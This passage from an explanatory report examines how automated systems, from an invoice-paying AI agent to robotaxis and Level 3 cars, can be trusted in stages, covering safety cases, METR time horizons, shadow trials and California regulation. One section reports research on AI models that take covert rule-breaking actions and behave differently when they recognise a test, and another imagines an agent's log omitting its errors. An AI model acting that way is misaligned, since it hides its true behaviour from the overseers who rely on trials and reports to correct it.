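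Of the 100 faulty systems at the imaginary wholesalers, 31 had their accident during the first 1,000 payments, before there was any record to rely on. With a prior of 90%, the chance of an accident at some point could be as high as 10% when the trial begins. Small stages can limit how many accidents happen before somebody stops the system, but they do not prevent the first one unless somebody finds the fault beforehand. A wholesaler that chooses to run a trial bears most of the loss itself, whereas a trial on a road may harm a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

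Some advocates of staged release accept this risk if developers react quickly. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* proposes that developers learn what they can from simulators and supervised driving, then remove the safety drivers on a trial basis. Developers would withdraw the cars very quickly if incidents were far more frequent than the safety goal allows. Koopman and Wagner argue that developers should not release a car they suspect is unsafe and then wait for several fatal crashes before acting.

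### Building on a safety case

Koopman would base each increase in operation on the safety case rather than test mileage. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Koopman and Wagner want it to combine testing and analysis before release, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation, and a safety culture in which developers do not lower their standards just because they can fix bugs later. Even a small pilot should begin only if there is good reason to expect it to be safe.

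Extensive testing can still miss many rare events. Suppose a developer collects 100 million miles of road data, uses it to simulate 10 billion miles of driving, and then drives 10 million test miles without an incident. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the road data. If there are 1,000 different kinds of event that rare, the data would miss about 370 of them. Once the cars were on sale, they would encounter one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles, and the developer would have no direct evidence of how the cars would respond.

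Feedback from operation can help because near misses are usually more common than accidents. Suppose the wholesaler's agent tries to pay a stranger once in 500 payments, and the bank fails to block one in 200 of those attempts. A stranger would receive money once in 100,000 payments, or about every ten years at 40 payments per working day. But the bank would block an attempt about every 12 or 13 working days. If somebody reads the list of blocked payments, the wholesaler will learn about the fault within weeks and can repair it before losing any money.

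The ten-year estimate is less reliable than the fortnightly warnings. It assumes that the block is as likely to stop this agent's mistakes as any others. If the agent could also add accounts to the approved list, the same error might cause both the agent and the block to fail. Bishop and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, where developers cannot estimate the effectiveness of an independent safety monitor separately from the car it protects.

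### What Bishop and colleagues can reply

Besides mileage, their method requires a prior, which has to come from evidence such as careful development, verification and testing. They say nobody would start even a small trial without some confidence of this kind. A safety case is the natural place to set out that evidence. They present their work as a mathematical version of the approach Koopman advocates, in which a developer keeps revising the safety case as evidence comes in.

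They can also point out that safety cases are sometimes wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how wrong a safety assessment can be. They express the effect of that doubt in a formula:

highest expected risk = chance the claim is right × risk claimed + chance the claim is wrong × risk in that case

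Suppose the accident risk given in a safety case is one in a billion per flight. An assessor is 99% sure this figure is right, but thinks the risk could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The expected risk could then be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake in the safety case. Stating an even lower figure would barely reduce the expected risk unless the assessor also became more confident in the safety case.

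Accident-free operation reduces this doubt, but slowly. In another of their examples, an assessor is 80% sure that the risk is no more than one in 100,000 per mission. She needs 1,000 accident-free missions before she can put the expected risk at no more than one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed limit.

Koopman and Wagner also accept that developers will have to release cars before they have conclusive evidence of safety. They would allow less confidence at release in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards, so their approach also exposes the public to some uncertainty. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can justify a number such as 90%. Koopman's objection is strong when a developer chooses its own prior and has a financial stake in the result, because the calculation will turn an optimistic guess into a precise-looking guarantee.

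One safeguard is to have somebody else test the claim. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence of good development practice and, separately, for independent checks that include statistical testing. It has usually applied this approach to systems that each provide one of several layers of protection in a power station, so no single system needs an extremely low failure rate. The wholesaler could similarly ask its auditor, rather than the vendor, to try to get a payment past the bank's block.

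## Does success on easy tasks carry over to harder or higher-stakes ones?

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has paid 1,500 small bills without an error. That is enough to show, by the rule of three, that it is at least as accurate on small bills as the clerks are on large ones. The finance director wants to hand over the £50,000 bills too, but this record could mislead her in three ways. The agent may be worse at large bills. She and the clerks may draw the wrong conclusions from its success about which other tasks it can do well. And the agent may act differently when more money is involved, or when it no longer appears to be on trial.

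### Errors on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 to see whether users could rely on them for questions that people find easy. They asked five kinds of questions, including sums, anagrams and science problems, and scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 as the percentage of people they expected to get it wrong.

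The models did worse as the questions got harder, so human judgements of difficulty were a useful guide. But the models also failed some of the easiest questions. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which errors were unlikely, except for GPT-4 on easy science questions.

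Newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People whom Zhou and colleagues asked to check the answers missed many of these errors, even on easy questions. The exceptions were easy sums and a wide range of anagrams, which anyone can verify quickly. Sticking to easy questions therefore offered little protection, which supports the earlier advice to start with tasks that are easy to check.

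These models are now old, and the study left out models that use software tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later found examples of the same problems in several 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These examples are anecdotal, so they show that the problems persisted but not how common they were.

More recent tests suggest that average accuracy is much higher but failures remain uneven. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on the same assessment task. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed outright in at least one other. Someone who tested each model only once could have ranked some of the unreliable ones among the best.

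*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found near-maximum accuracy on structured multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required calculating probabilities or involved knowledge that was still changing, and models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. If the wholesaler used a second vendor's model to check its agent's work, that model might correctly agree with the agent on most bills but repeat its mistakes on some of the worst ones.

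Agents can also lose their advantage as a job grows. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, had six models try to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already spent two years optimising. It estimated the budget at which each agent stopped being better value than a person. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates from $0 to $3,300, although each agent could spend up to $10,000. The figures for human cost were very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But a firm that had tried the agents only on small budgets would have overestimated what a larger budget would buy.

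### How the required reliability limits the task

How far success carries over to harder tasks depends on the success rate a firm needs, as METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts a model will succeed with a given probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals and AI agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber-security. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

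In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. The same model could therefore be ready for a two-day job if it may fail half the time, but only for a morning's work if it may fail one time in five.

How often it may fail depends on the stakes. As in the assembly-line game, leaving the task to the agent pays off on average only when

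probability of success > loss from a failure ÷ (loss from a failure + saving from a success)

METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success rates. The lower rows of the table extend the same kind of curve to higher success rates. These estimates assume the published horizons are exactly 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80%, and they use the logarithm of task length, as METR's method does.

| Loss from a failure, compared with the saving from a success | Success rate needed | Longest task |
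|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | At least 16 hours |
| 4 times as much | 80% | About 3 hours |
| 9 times as much | 90% | About 70 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 19 times as much | 95% | About 27 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99 times as much | 99% | About 4 minutes (extrapolated) |

The extrapolated rows are very rough. If the 50% horizon were really 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at three hours, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would drop to about 45 seconds. METR declines to publish a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we can't learn anything about reliable performance from a graph that requires only 50% success. That goes a little far, since the 80% figures exist and have risen similarly, but nobody has good data at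 the level of reliability that a £50,000 payment would require.

Even the published horizons are uncertain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. For Claude Opus 4.6, released three months earlier, the central estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

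A horizon also averages over tasks that differ greatly. An agent built on GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that tested such an agent on one two-hour task would learn rather little about how it would do on the next. But the firm can find consistent failures by testing and then include them in its statement of limits.

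The tasks are also more forgiving than much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them punish mistakes and none involves dealing with other agents. Under those conditions, software can do well by trying something, seeing an error message and trying again, but it gets only one attempt at an action such as a bank transfer.

In November 2026, METR broadened the tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the gains were weaker on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America,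 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation is the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Easily checked tasks are also attractive for a low-risk trial, so an organisation that starts with them may be starting with the work at which its system is unusually good. The wholesaler can check automatically whether a payment matches an invoice, but 1,500 correct payments are hardly evidence of how well the system would decide whether to withhold payment from a struggling supplier that has sent poor goods.

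Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than forecasts built on METR's measurements, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is between different kinds of work, which limits it as a criticism of METR. But an organisation deciding what to hand over next needs to know how much horizons differ from one kind of work to another.

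### What people conclude from a success

Users who see a system do one task well form an opinion about how it will do on the next, usually without seeing a horizon or an error rate. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of people making this kind of judgment, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to following the positions of football players. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different one correctly, and could then revise the estimate.

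For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. When they did, the changes were regular enough that a small language model trained on the responses could predict them. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, seeing a model get a simple question about colour wrong would lower people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, while seeing it get the colour question right would barely affect them. This fits the earlier finding that an aid's failures on easy trials made people ignore it on difficult ones.

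The revisions were often wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong. Others saw it keep track of three players who swapped positions, but it failed a question with almost the same wording.

Because people choose which tasks to give a system, such mistakes can make a more capable system perform worse in use. Suppose the wholesaler compares two agents on 300 bills, 100 each in sterling, euros and dollars. The first agent can handle only sterling. The clerks quickly notice this and give it only the sterling bills, all of which it gets right. The second handles sterling and dollars but misreads euros. The clerks see it process a bill in dollars, conclude that it can deal with foreign currency, and give it all 300 bills. It gets the 100 euro bills wrong.

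Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's predicted expectations matched each model's answers, and varied the penalty for misplaced confidence. GPT-4 scored best for a user who would rely on a model with more than a 50% chance of being right. For a user who required 99%, GPT-4 scored worst and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored best. They conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

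The differences at 99% were small, however: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers. These scores correspond to an average confidence of roughly 62% in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% in Alpaca's. The score also doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca got 60 wrong, people who relied on answers in proportion to their confidence would accept about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The results are better evidence that people fail to recognise where a capable model goes wrong than that they would be safer with a weak one.

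The study also covered only what people conclude from a single answer, and a clerk who has watched an agent for months has far more to go on. Research on robots provides some evidence about people who watch a system work. In *Multi-task trust transfer for human–robot interaction* (2020), Soh, Xie and colleagues had people watch a robot do household tasks or ride in a simulated self-driving car, then asked how far they trusted the machine to do other tasks. How much trust carried over depended on how similar people thought the tasks were, how difficult the tasks were, and whether the machine had succeeded. These are sensible things to consider, but two tasks that look alike to a person can be quite different for the software, as with the two football questions.

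Before the wholesaler widens the agent's scope, it can find out how well its clerks expect the agent to handle new kinds of bill. It could describe ten kinds the agent has never paid live, ask each clerk how many in 100 it would get right, and then run the agent on old invoices of each kind. If a clerk says 95 for part-deliveries and the agent gets 75 right, she would probably have checked too few of them. If she says 60 for bills in dollars and it gets 99 right, she would have wasted time checking them.

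### Systems that act differently when more is at stake

A system can have the skill to do important work and still behave differently on it, and the cause may be ordinary. For example, the vendor's software might send every payment above £10,000 through a separate banking service with its own settings for account numbers. Making £200 payments would never test that service, because they don't go through it.

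Some AI models also act differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, examined covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds information and hides having done so. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions.

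This makes a record of safe operation weaker evidence, and extra trials cannot fix that. Suppose the finance director thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has an ordinary fault, which causes an error in one payment in 500, whatever the payment's size. A sound agent would certainly complete 1,500 payments without an error, while one with the fault would have about a 5% chance of doing so. An error-free trial would therefore lower the director's estimate of the probability of the fault from 5% to about 0.3%.

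Now suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent pays correctly when a payment looks small or experimental but makes errors on all other payments. This agent would get through the trial without an error, as a sound one would. Since a clean record is equally likely in both cases, the probability stays at 5% after 1,500 payments or 150,000.

There is no particular reason to suspect that a narrow invoice program would behave differently during a trial, and a trial on real bills is less artificial than a laboratory test. The worry is greater for agents built on general-purpose models, which can pick up many clues that they are in a trial, such as a payment limit in their instructions, a supplier called "Test Ltd", or account balances that never change. Removing such clues helps, but the developer may not know which ones matter. Evidence from the important work itself is more useful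 than a longer trial on unimportant work.

### Skills in common and steps in between

An agent's record on small bills is most credible as evidence about large ones when the agent does the same things for both. The earlier condition that future use should resemble past use applies here to the content of each bill, not its size. Suppose some suppliers sell their invoices to a finance company, and the wholesaler must then pay that company instead of the supplier. Both accounts are on file, and the agent sometimes chooses the wrong one.

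| Kind of bill | Errors on 10,000 small bills | Expected errors on 1,000 large bills |
|---|---|---|
| Payable to the supplier | 10 in 9,900 | About 1 in 800 |
| Sold to a finance company | 10 in 100 | 20 in 200 |
| All bills | 20 (0.2%) | About 21 (2.1%) |

The agent's overall error rate on small bills is 0.2%, the same as the clerks' rate on large ones. The finance director should expect the agent to make about 21 errors in 1,000 large bills, rather than the two that this rate would imply. The agent errs more often on invoices sold to a finance company, and these are 20 times as common among large bills. At £20,000 an error, that would cost about £420,000, compared with £40,000 for the clerks. The agent is no worse at either kind of invoice when the bill is large, so its record carries over well once she separates the two kinds. That record is a reason to leave the sold invoices with the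 clerks and give the agent some of the others.

Reweighting works only for differences that someone has recorded. For example, a large bill might come with a contract that lets the wholesaler hold back part of the money until the goods pass inspection. If no small bill has such a contract, the record has no comparable cases to reweight.

Intermediate tasks can reveal a difference that the predictions left out before it becomes expensive. If the agent moves from £500 bills to £2,000, then £10,000 and then £50,000, the finance director can write down the error rate she expects at each step and compare it with the result. If she predicts two errors in 1,000 bills of up to £2,000 and finds 15, her way of predicting from one stage to the next has failed, even if the firm can afford those errors. She should find out why before using it again. Correct predictions at two or three steps support the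 next prediction better than a very long record at the first step.

Steps help less when the new task is of a different kind. There is no halfway stage between paying an existing supplier and deciding whether a new supplier is genuine. Increasing payment sizes would also leave the ordinary fault in the separate banking service hidden until the agent first made a payment over £10,000, so one step should be just above that limit.

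### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, people record the system's decisions on real cases but don't carry them out. Hospitals use a similar arrangement called a silent trial. At the wholesaler, the clerks would keep paying the large bills while the agent received the same invoices and produced the payments it would have made. The agent's wrong payments, which would otherwise lose an average of £20,000 each, would only take time to investigate.

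This lets the firm test the agent on high-stakes cases in a low-stakes trial. The agent handles the real mix of large bills, including the sold invoices and the odd contracts, so the firm does not have to guess from its performance on small ones. If the wholesaler receives 20 large bills a week and the agent gets 2% of them wrong, there is a 95% chance that at least one error will appear within 150 bills, or less than eight weeks. Showing that the agent is as accurate as the clerks would require 1,500 large bills without an error, which would take about a year and a half. The firm can shorten that by adding old invoices, provided the agent cannot see how the clerks paid them.

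In the comparison, the clerk should decide before she sees the agent's answer, because otherwise she may copy it and hide a disagreement. When the two disagree, a third person should work out who was right, since clerks also make mistakes. The comparison can't reveal an error when both make the same one, so somebody should also check a sample of the cases on which they agreed. Using another AI model for that check would be risky if it tends to fail on the same bills as the agent.

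Shadow operation also can't show how the agent would handle the results of its own actions. If the agent would have emailed a supplier to query a bill, the supplier never gets the email, so the firm can't see how the agent would have dealt with the reply. The more exchanges a task involves, the less of it a shadow record covers. The method suits paying an ordinary invoice, which is nearly a single decision, but not negotiating a price.

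Shadow operation also does not fully remove the problem of systems that recognise a test. If the agent's instructions state that its payments will not go through, the agent can tell that it is being tested. The firm would do better to let the agent use its normal screens and have the bank discard the payments afterwards, though an agent that can read the bank statement might still notice that its payments never appear. A short period of live payments, with a clerk approving each one before the money leaves, would cover what shadow operation cannot.

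The clerks can also learn from the shadow record. Before opening the agent's answer to a large bill, each clerk could guess whether it will be right. After a few weeks, without losing any money, the firm would have the agent's error rate on large bills and a list of the kinds of bill where the clerks trusted it too much or too little.

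## How have self-driving vehicles and military aircraft been introduced in stages?

Self-driving cars have no equivalent of the £60 invoices on which a wholesaler can start its agent, because even a slow trip through a quiet suburb can kill someone. Developers of self-driving cars and military aircraft have had to restrict other things, such as where the machine travels, how fast it goes, when it may take control and whether it may operate without a person beside the controls. They have differed considerably in what evidence they required before loosening a limit, and in whether outsiders could see it.

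### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to obtain separate permits, in order, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating outside a testing programme. The DMV announced the current rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

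| Stage for a driverless car | Who can take over | Testing needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the car | 50,000 miles |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the driver's seat; remote staff can stop the car | Another 50,000 miles |
| Deployment | As above | 25,000 miles for each major change |

Heavy lorries, which the state used to exclude, must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage. The company must spread those miles across its chosen operational design domain, so it can't drive them all on one easy road.

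California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires test drivers to learn the system's capabilities and limitations behind the wheel from an experienced driver, and to practise recovering from hazards. Their training must also match their experience to the technical maturity of the software. This requirement fits Koopman's warning that a test car can need better supervision as its failures become less frequent.

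California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a company deploying a self-driving car to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its stated domain. The company must also list the weather, traffic and road conditions that the car cannot handle reliably, and explain how the car will react to them. If the company sells cars to private owners, it must plan how to teach these limits to them and to people who buy the cars second-hand. Each owner must accept an agreement about the system's capabilities and restrictions before first using it.

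Once a company has a deployment permit, seven kinds of change need fresh approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles an hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation.

This list does not include fleet size or software updates. A company could therefore put ten times as many cars on the same streets, or change how they drive, without triggering the 25,000-mile requirement. Either change makes the existing safety record less useful, because a larger fleet exceeds the miles in that record sooner and an update changes the system it describes. The DMV can still intervene afterwards, because the company has to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck.

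The rules also let the DMV scale back a company's operations by cutting the number of cars, shrinking the area, shortening the hours or ordering the company to put a test driver back in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

### What 50,000 miles can show

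The mileage requirement is easy to meet and provides little evidence of safety. The fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined, averaging 25 miles an hour, would cover the required 50,000 miles in 20 hours. At the rate they used for human drivers, 77 injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would injure someone in about one of every 26 tests of that length. Cars that injured people ten times as often would still have a 68% chance of finishing the test without injuring anyone.

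So the miles can reveal a car that is plainly unready, but they cannot establish that it is as safe as a human driver. That judgement depends mostly on the safety case, which companies must now submit at every stage. It has to cover the hardware, software, AI, cyber-security and daily operations, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), the earlier rules required the manufacturer to certify that it had tested the car and was satisfied that it was safe. The 2026 rules keep that certificate but no longer let the manufacturer alone judge the argument behind it.

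Finally, the company's testing must satisfy the DMV that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the rules do not define this phrase and leave the department a great deal of discretion. They also set no maximum number of collisions or system failures. A company can therefore know how many miles it needs but have little idea whether its results will be good enough.

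Koopman's more basic objection is that tests of unreasonable risk, as used in recalls and safety standards, mostly catch specific defects that somebody can identify and fix. In his example, every car in a city drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no particular fault to recall, but the roads would be more dangerous than they are now, because most drivers today are older and safer. California's wording allows officials to consider overall crash rates but doesn't require them to.

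Fewer companies reach each later stage. Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024* counted 31 companies with permits to test with a driver, six with permits for driverless testing and three with permits for deployment. On 23 October 2026, California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permits to test with a driver. These numbers do not show how many companies the DMV held back, because some may never have wanted to run a driverless service in California.

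### Waymo

Waymo began its driverless service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide streets and very little rain. In 2017 it started testing cars there with nobody in the driver's seat, while most of its passengers continued to ride with a safety driver. It opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in an area of about 50 square miles. It then expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, where traffic is denser and the streets are harder to drive, but ordinary passengers could not take a driverless car on the motorway until November 2025.

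Growth since then has been much faster. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, in ten cities, seven of them added within the previous year (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). In September 2026 the company opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet now exceeds 4,000 vehicles, and it plans to start in London and Munich (RTTNews, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

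The steps have also become larger. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), roughly five times the size of its first public driverless area.

Waymo still introduces some changes gradually. In a new city, it invites a few of the people who have signed up, then opens the service more widely. It introduced its new minivan, the Ojai, similarly. In August, all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles gained access to the van (Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Waymo already had years of experience in those cities. But two weeks later it opened in Denver and San Diego using only Ojais, introducing a new vehicle and a new city at the same time. If crashes rose in Denver, the company would have to work out whether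 the van, the city or the combination was responsible, though its record with the van elsewhere would help.

Developers of self-driving cars have mostly decided for themselves when to take each step. Waymo has published the categories its managers use to judge whether a car is ready, but not the numbers a car must reach. California's permits set minimum requirements for part of the service, but they do not apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida. For example, Liberal.gr noted early in 2026 that Tesla lacked the permits for fully driverless operation in California, but by September Tesla was offering driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Miami and several other cities outside the state.

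Some of Waymo's problems seldom cause crashes, so its rate of injuries per mile would hardly reflect them. Federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials have complained about stalled cars that police officers or firefighters sometimes have to move.

### How good is the crash comparison?

Noema reports that Waymo's vehicles had 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, a figure based on Waymo's own analysis. That is enough driving to compare serious injuries fairly well, but not deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only two or three deaths over that distance, so one fatal crash more or less could greatly change the result.

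Koopman accepts that the industry has made progress towards fair comparisons with human drivers, but says they remain difficult. A robotaxi is usually a new car with modern safety features, while the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and 20-year-old cars without stability control. Even a fair comparison describes the past, and it becomes a less certain guide to the future with every new city, vehicle or software version. This is a serious limitation for a company that added seven cities in a year.

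Another difference is that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to state data reported by Hubbard. An empty car that hits a wall injures nobody inside, so a robotaxi could have fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver without driving any better. But empty miles could not explain a 94% reduction. If half the miles are empty and occupied robotaxis carry about as many people as ordinary cars, injuries to the car's own occupants would fall by about half, and injuries to pedestrians would not fall at all.

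Koopman's larger complaint is that an average can hide what he calls a risk hot spot, a pattern of harms that have something in common. He asks the reader to imagine that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by cars running red lights. Hardly anyone would accept this, despite the lower total. He wants a car to meet several conditions, with no credit on one making up for failure on another. They include not increasing the risk to any identifiable group of road users and not breaking the law more than a reasonable driver would.

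Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is large enough to limit how bad such a hot spot could be. For every 100 serious crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo had about six. Even if all six had hurt cyclists, cyclists would be worse off only if human drivers would have hurt them in fewer than six of the 100. The average is therefore fairly reassuring about large groups, such as pedestrians as a whole, but much less so about rare situations, such as children getting off a school bus.

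He also objects to companies that leave out crashes for which another driver was to blame. If a driver runs a red light and a robotaxi has time to stop but carries on, the other driver is at fault, but a careful human would have avoided the collision. Counting all serious crashes, whoever caused them, addresses part of this objection. Addressing the rest would require examining individual crashes to judge whether a skilled driver could have prevented them.

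### Cruise

Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, also expanded its service in steps. In addition to their DMV permits, robotaxi companies in California need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. In June 2022 the CPUC allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. On 10 August 2023 it allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, although fire officials had complained that robotaxis were getting in the way of their crews.

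A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which moving out of traffic is usually sensible. Driverless cars are normally required to reach a safe state, but here the attempt to do so added to her injuries. A company could drive 50,000 test miles many times over without encountering this sequence of events.

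The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

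Cruise admitted in 2024 to giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* shows three of Cruise's passenger permits as suspended. Cruise had kept its permit to test with a driver, but its name no longer appears on the DMV's list for October 2026.

The crash alone cannot show that expanding the service made such crashes more likely per mile, though more cars on more streets for more hours will encounter more unusual events. Expansion did leave less time between steps. The fire-engine collision came seven days after the CPUC's vote, and the DMV then had to negotiate a smaller fleet during the rollout. The 2026 rules give the DMV explicit power to order a fleet reduction.

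Regulators saw a tiny part of what Cruise's cars did and relied on the company to tell them about the rest. After the dragging, the DMV had to wonder what else Cruise had not reported, and it could not settle that by looking at a long record of safe miles, because Cruise had supplied the record too. Under the current rules, the DMV can respond to an unsafe car with a restriction aimed at the fault, and it can suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer misrepresents safety information. Similarly, the wholesaler may need to lower the limit for an agent that mispays a bill, but if the agent's log leaves out mispaid bills, the wholesaler has reason to doubt every entry.

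### A speed limit for private cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a private car steers, brakes and accelerates within its lane while the driver does something else. The countries that apply UN vehicle rules adopted it in June 2020 as the first international regulation for a Level 3 system, the kind that can prompt the driver to take over. At first the regulation limited the system to 60 kilometres an hour and to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, so in practice it could be used only in motorway traffic jams.

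Regulation 157 removes the driver's duty to watch the road while the system is working. Drivers of the partly automated cars discussed earlier have to watch the road throughout, which many fail to do. Under the regulation, the car must check that the driver is available and give her time to respond when it signals her to take over. If she does not respond, it must slow down and stop by itself.

Limiting speed is useful because it makes the driving task easier and a crash less severe. With firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour and about 109 metres from 130. At the higher speed, its sensors must therefore recognise an obstacle from much further away. The car also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy to lose in a crash.

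In June 2022 the same countries raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automated lane changes, with effect from January 2023. Regulators relied mainly on stricter technical requirements and tests for the faster systems. There was hardly any record of low-speed driving to draw on. Honda had leased 100 cars with a comparable system in Japan, and Mercedes-Benz had put the first one approved in Germany on sale only the month before. The requirements and tests may have been good grounds for the change, but relying on them made the 60-kilometre-an-hour stage less of a trial than it looked.

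Manufacturers still choose how much of the permitted speed range to use. Mercedes-Benz began at 60 kilometres an hour and obtained approval in Germany for 95 at the end of 2024, choosing to stay well below the legal maximum.

### Taking control at the last moment

The US Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to keep fighter pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. This sometimes happens when pilots lose their bearings, become absorbed in a target or faint under high acceleration. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

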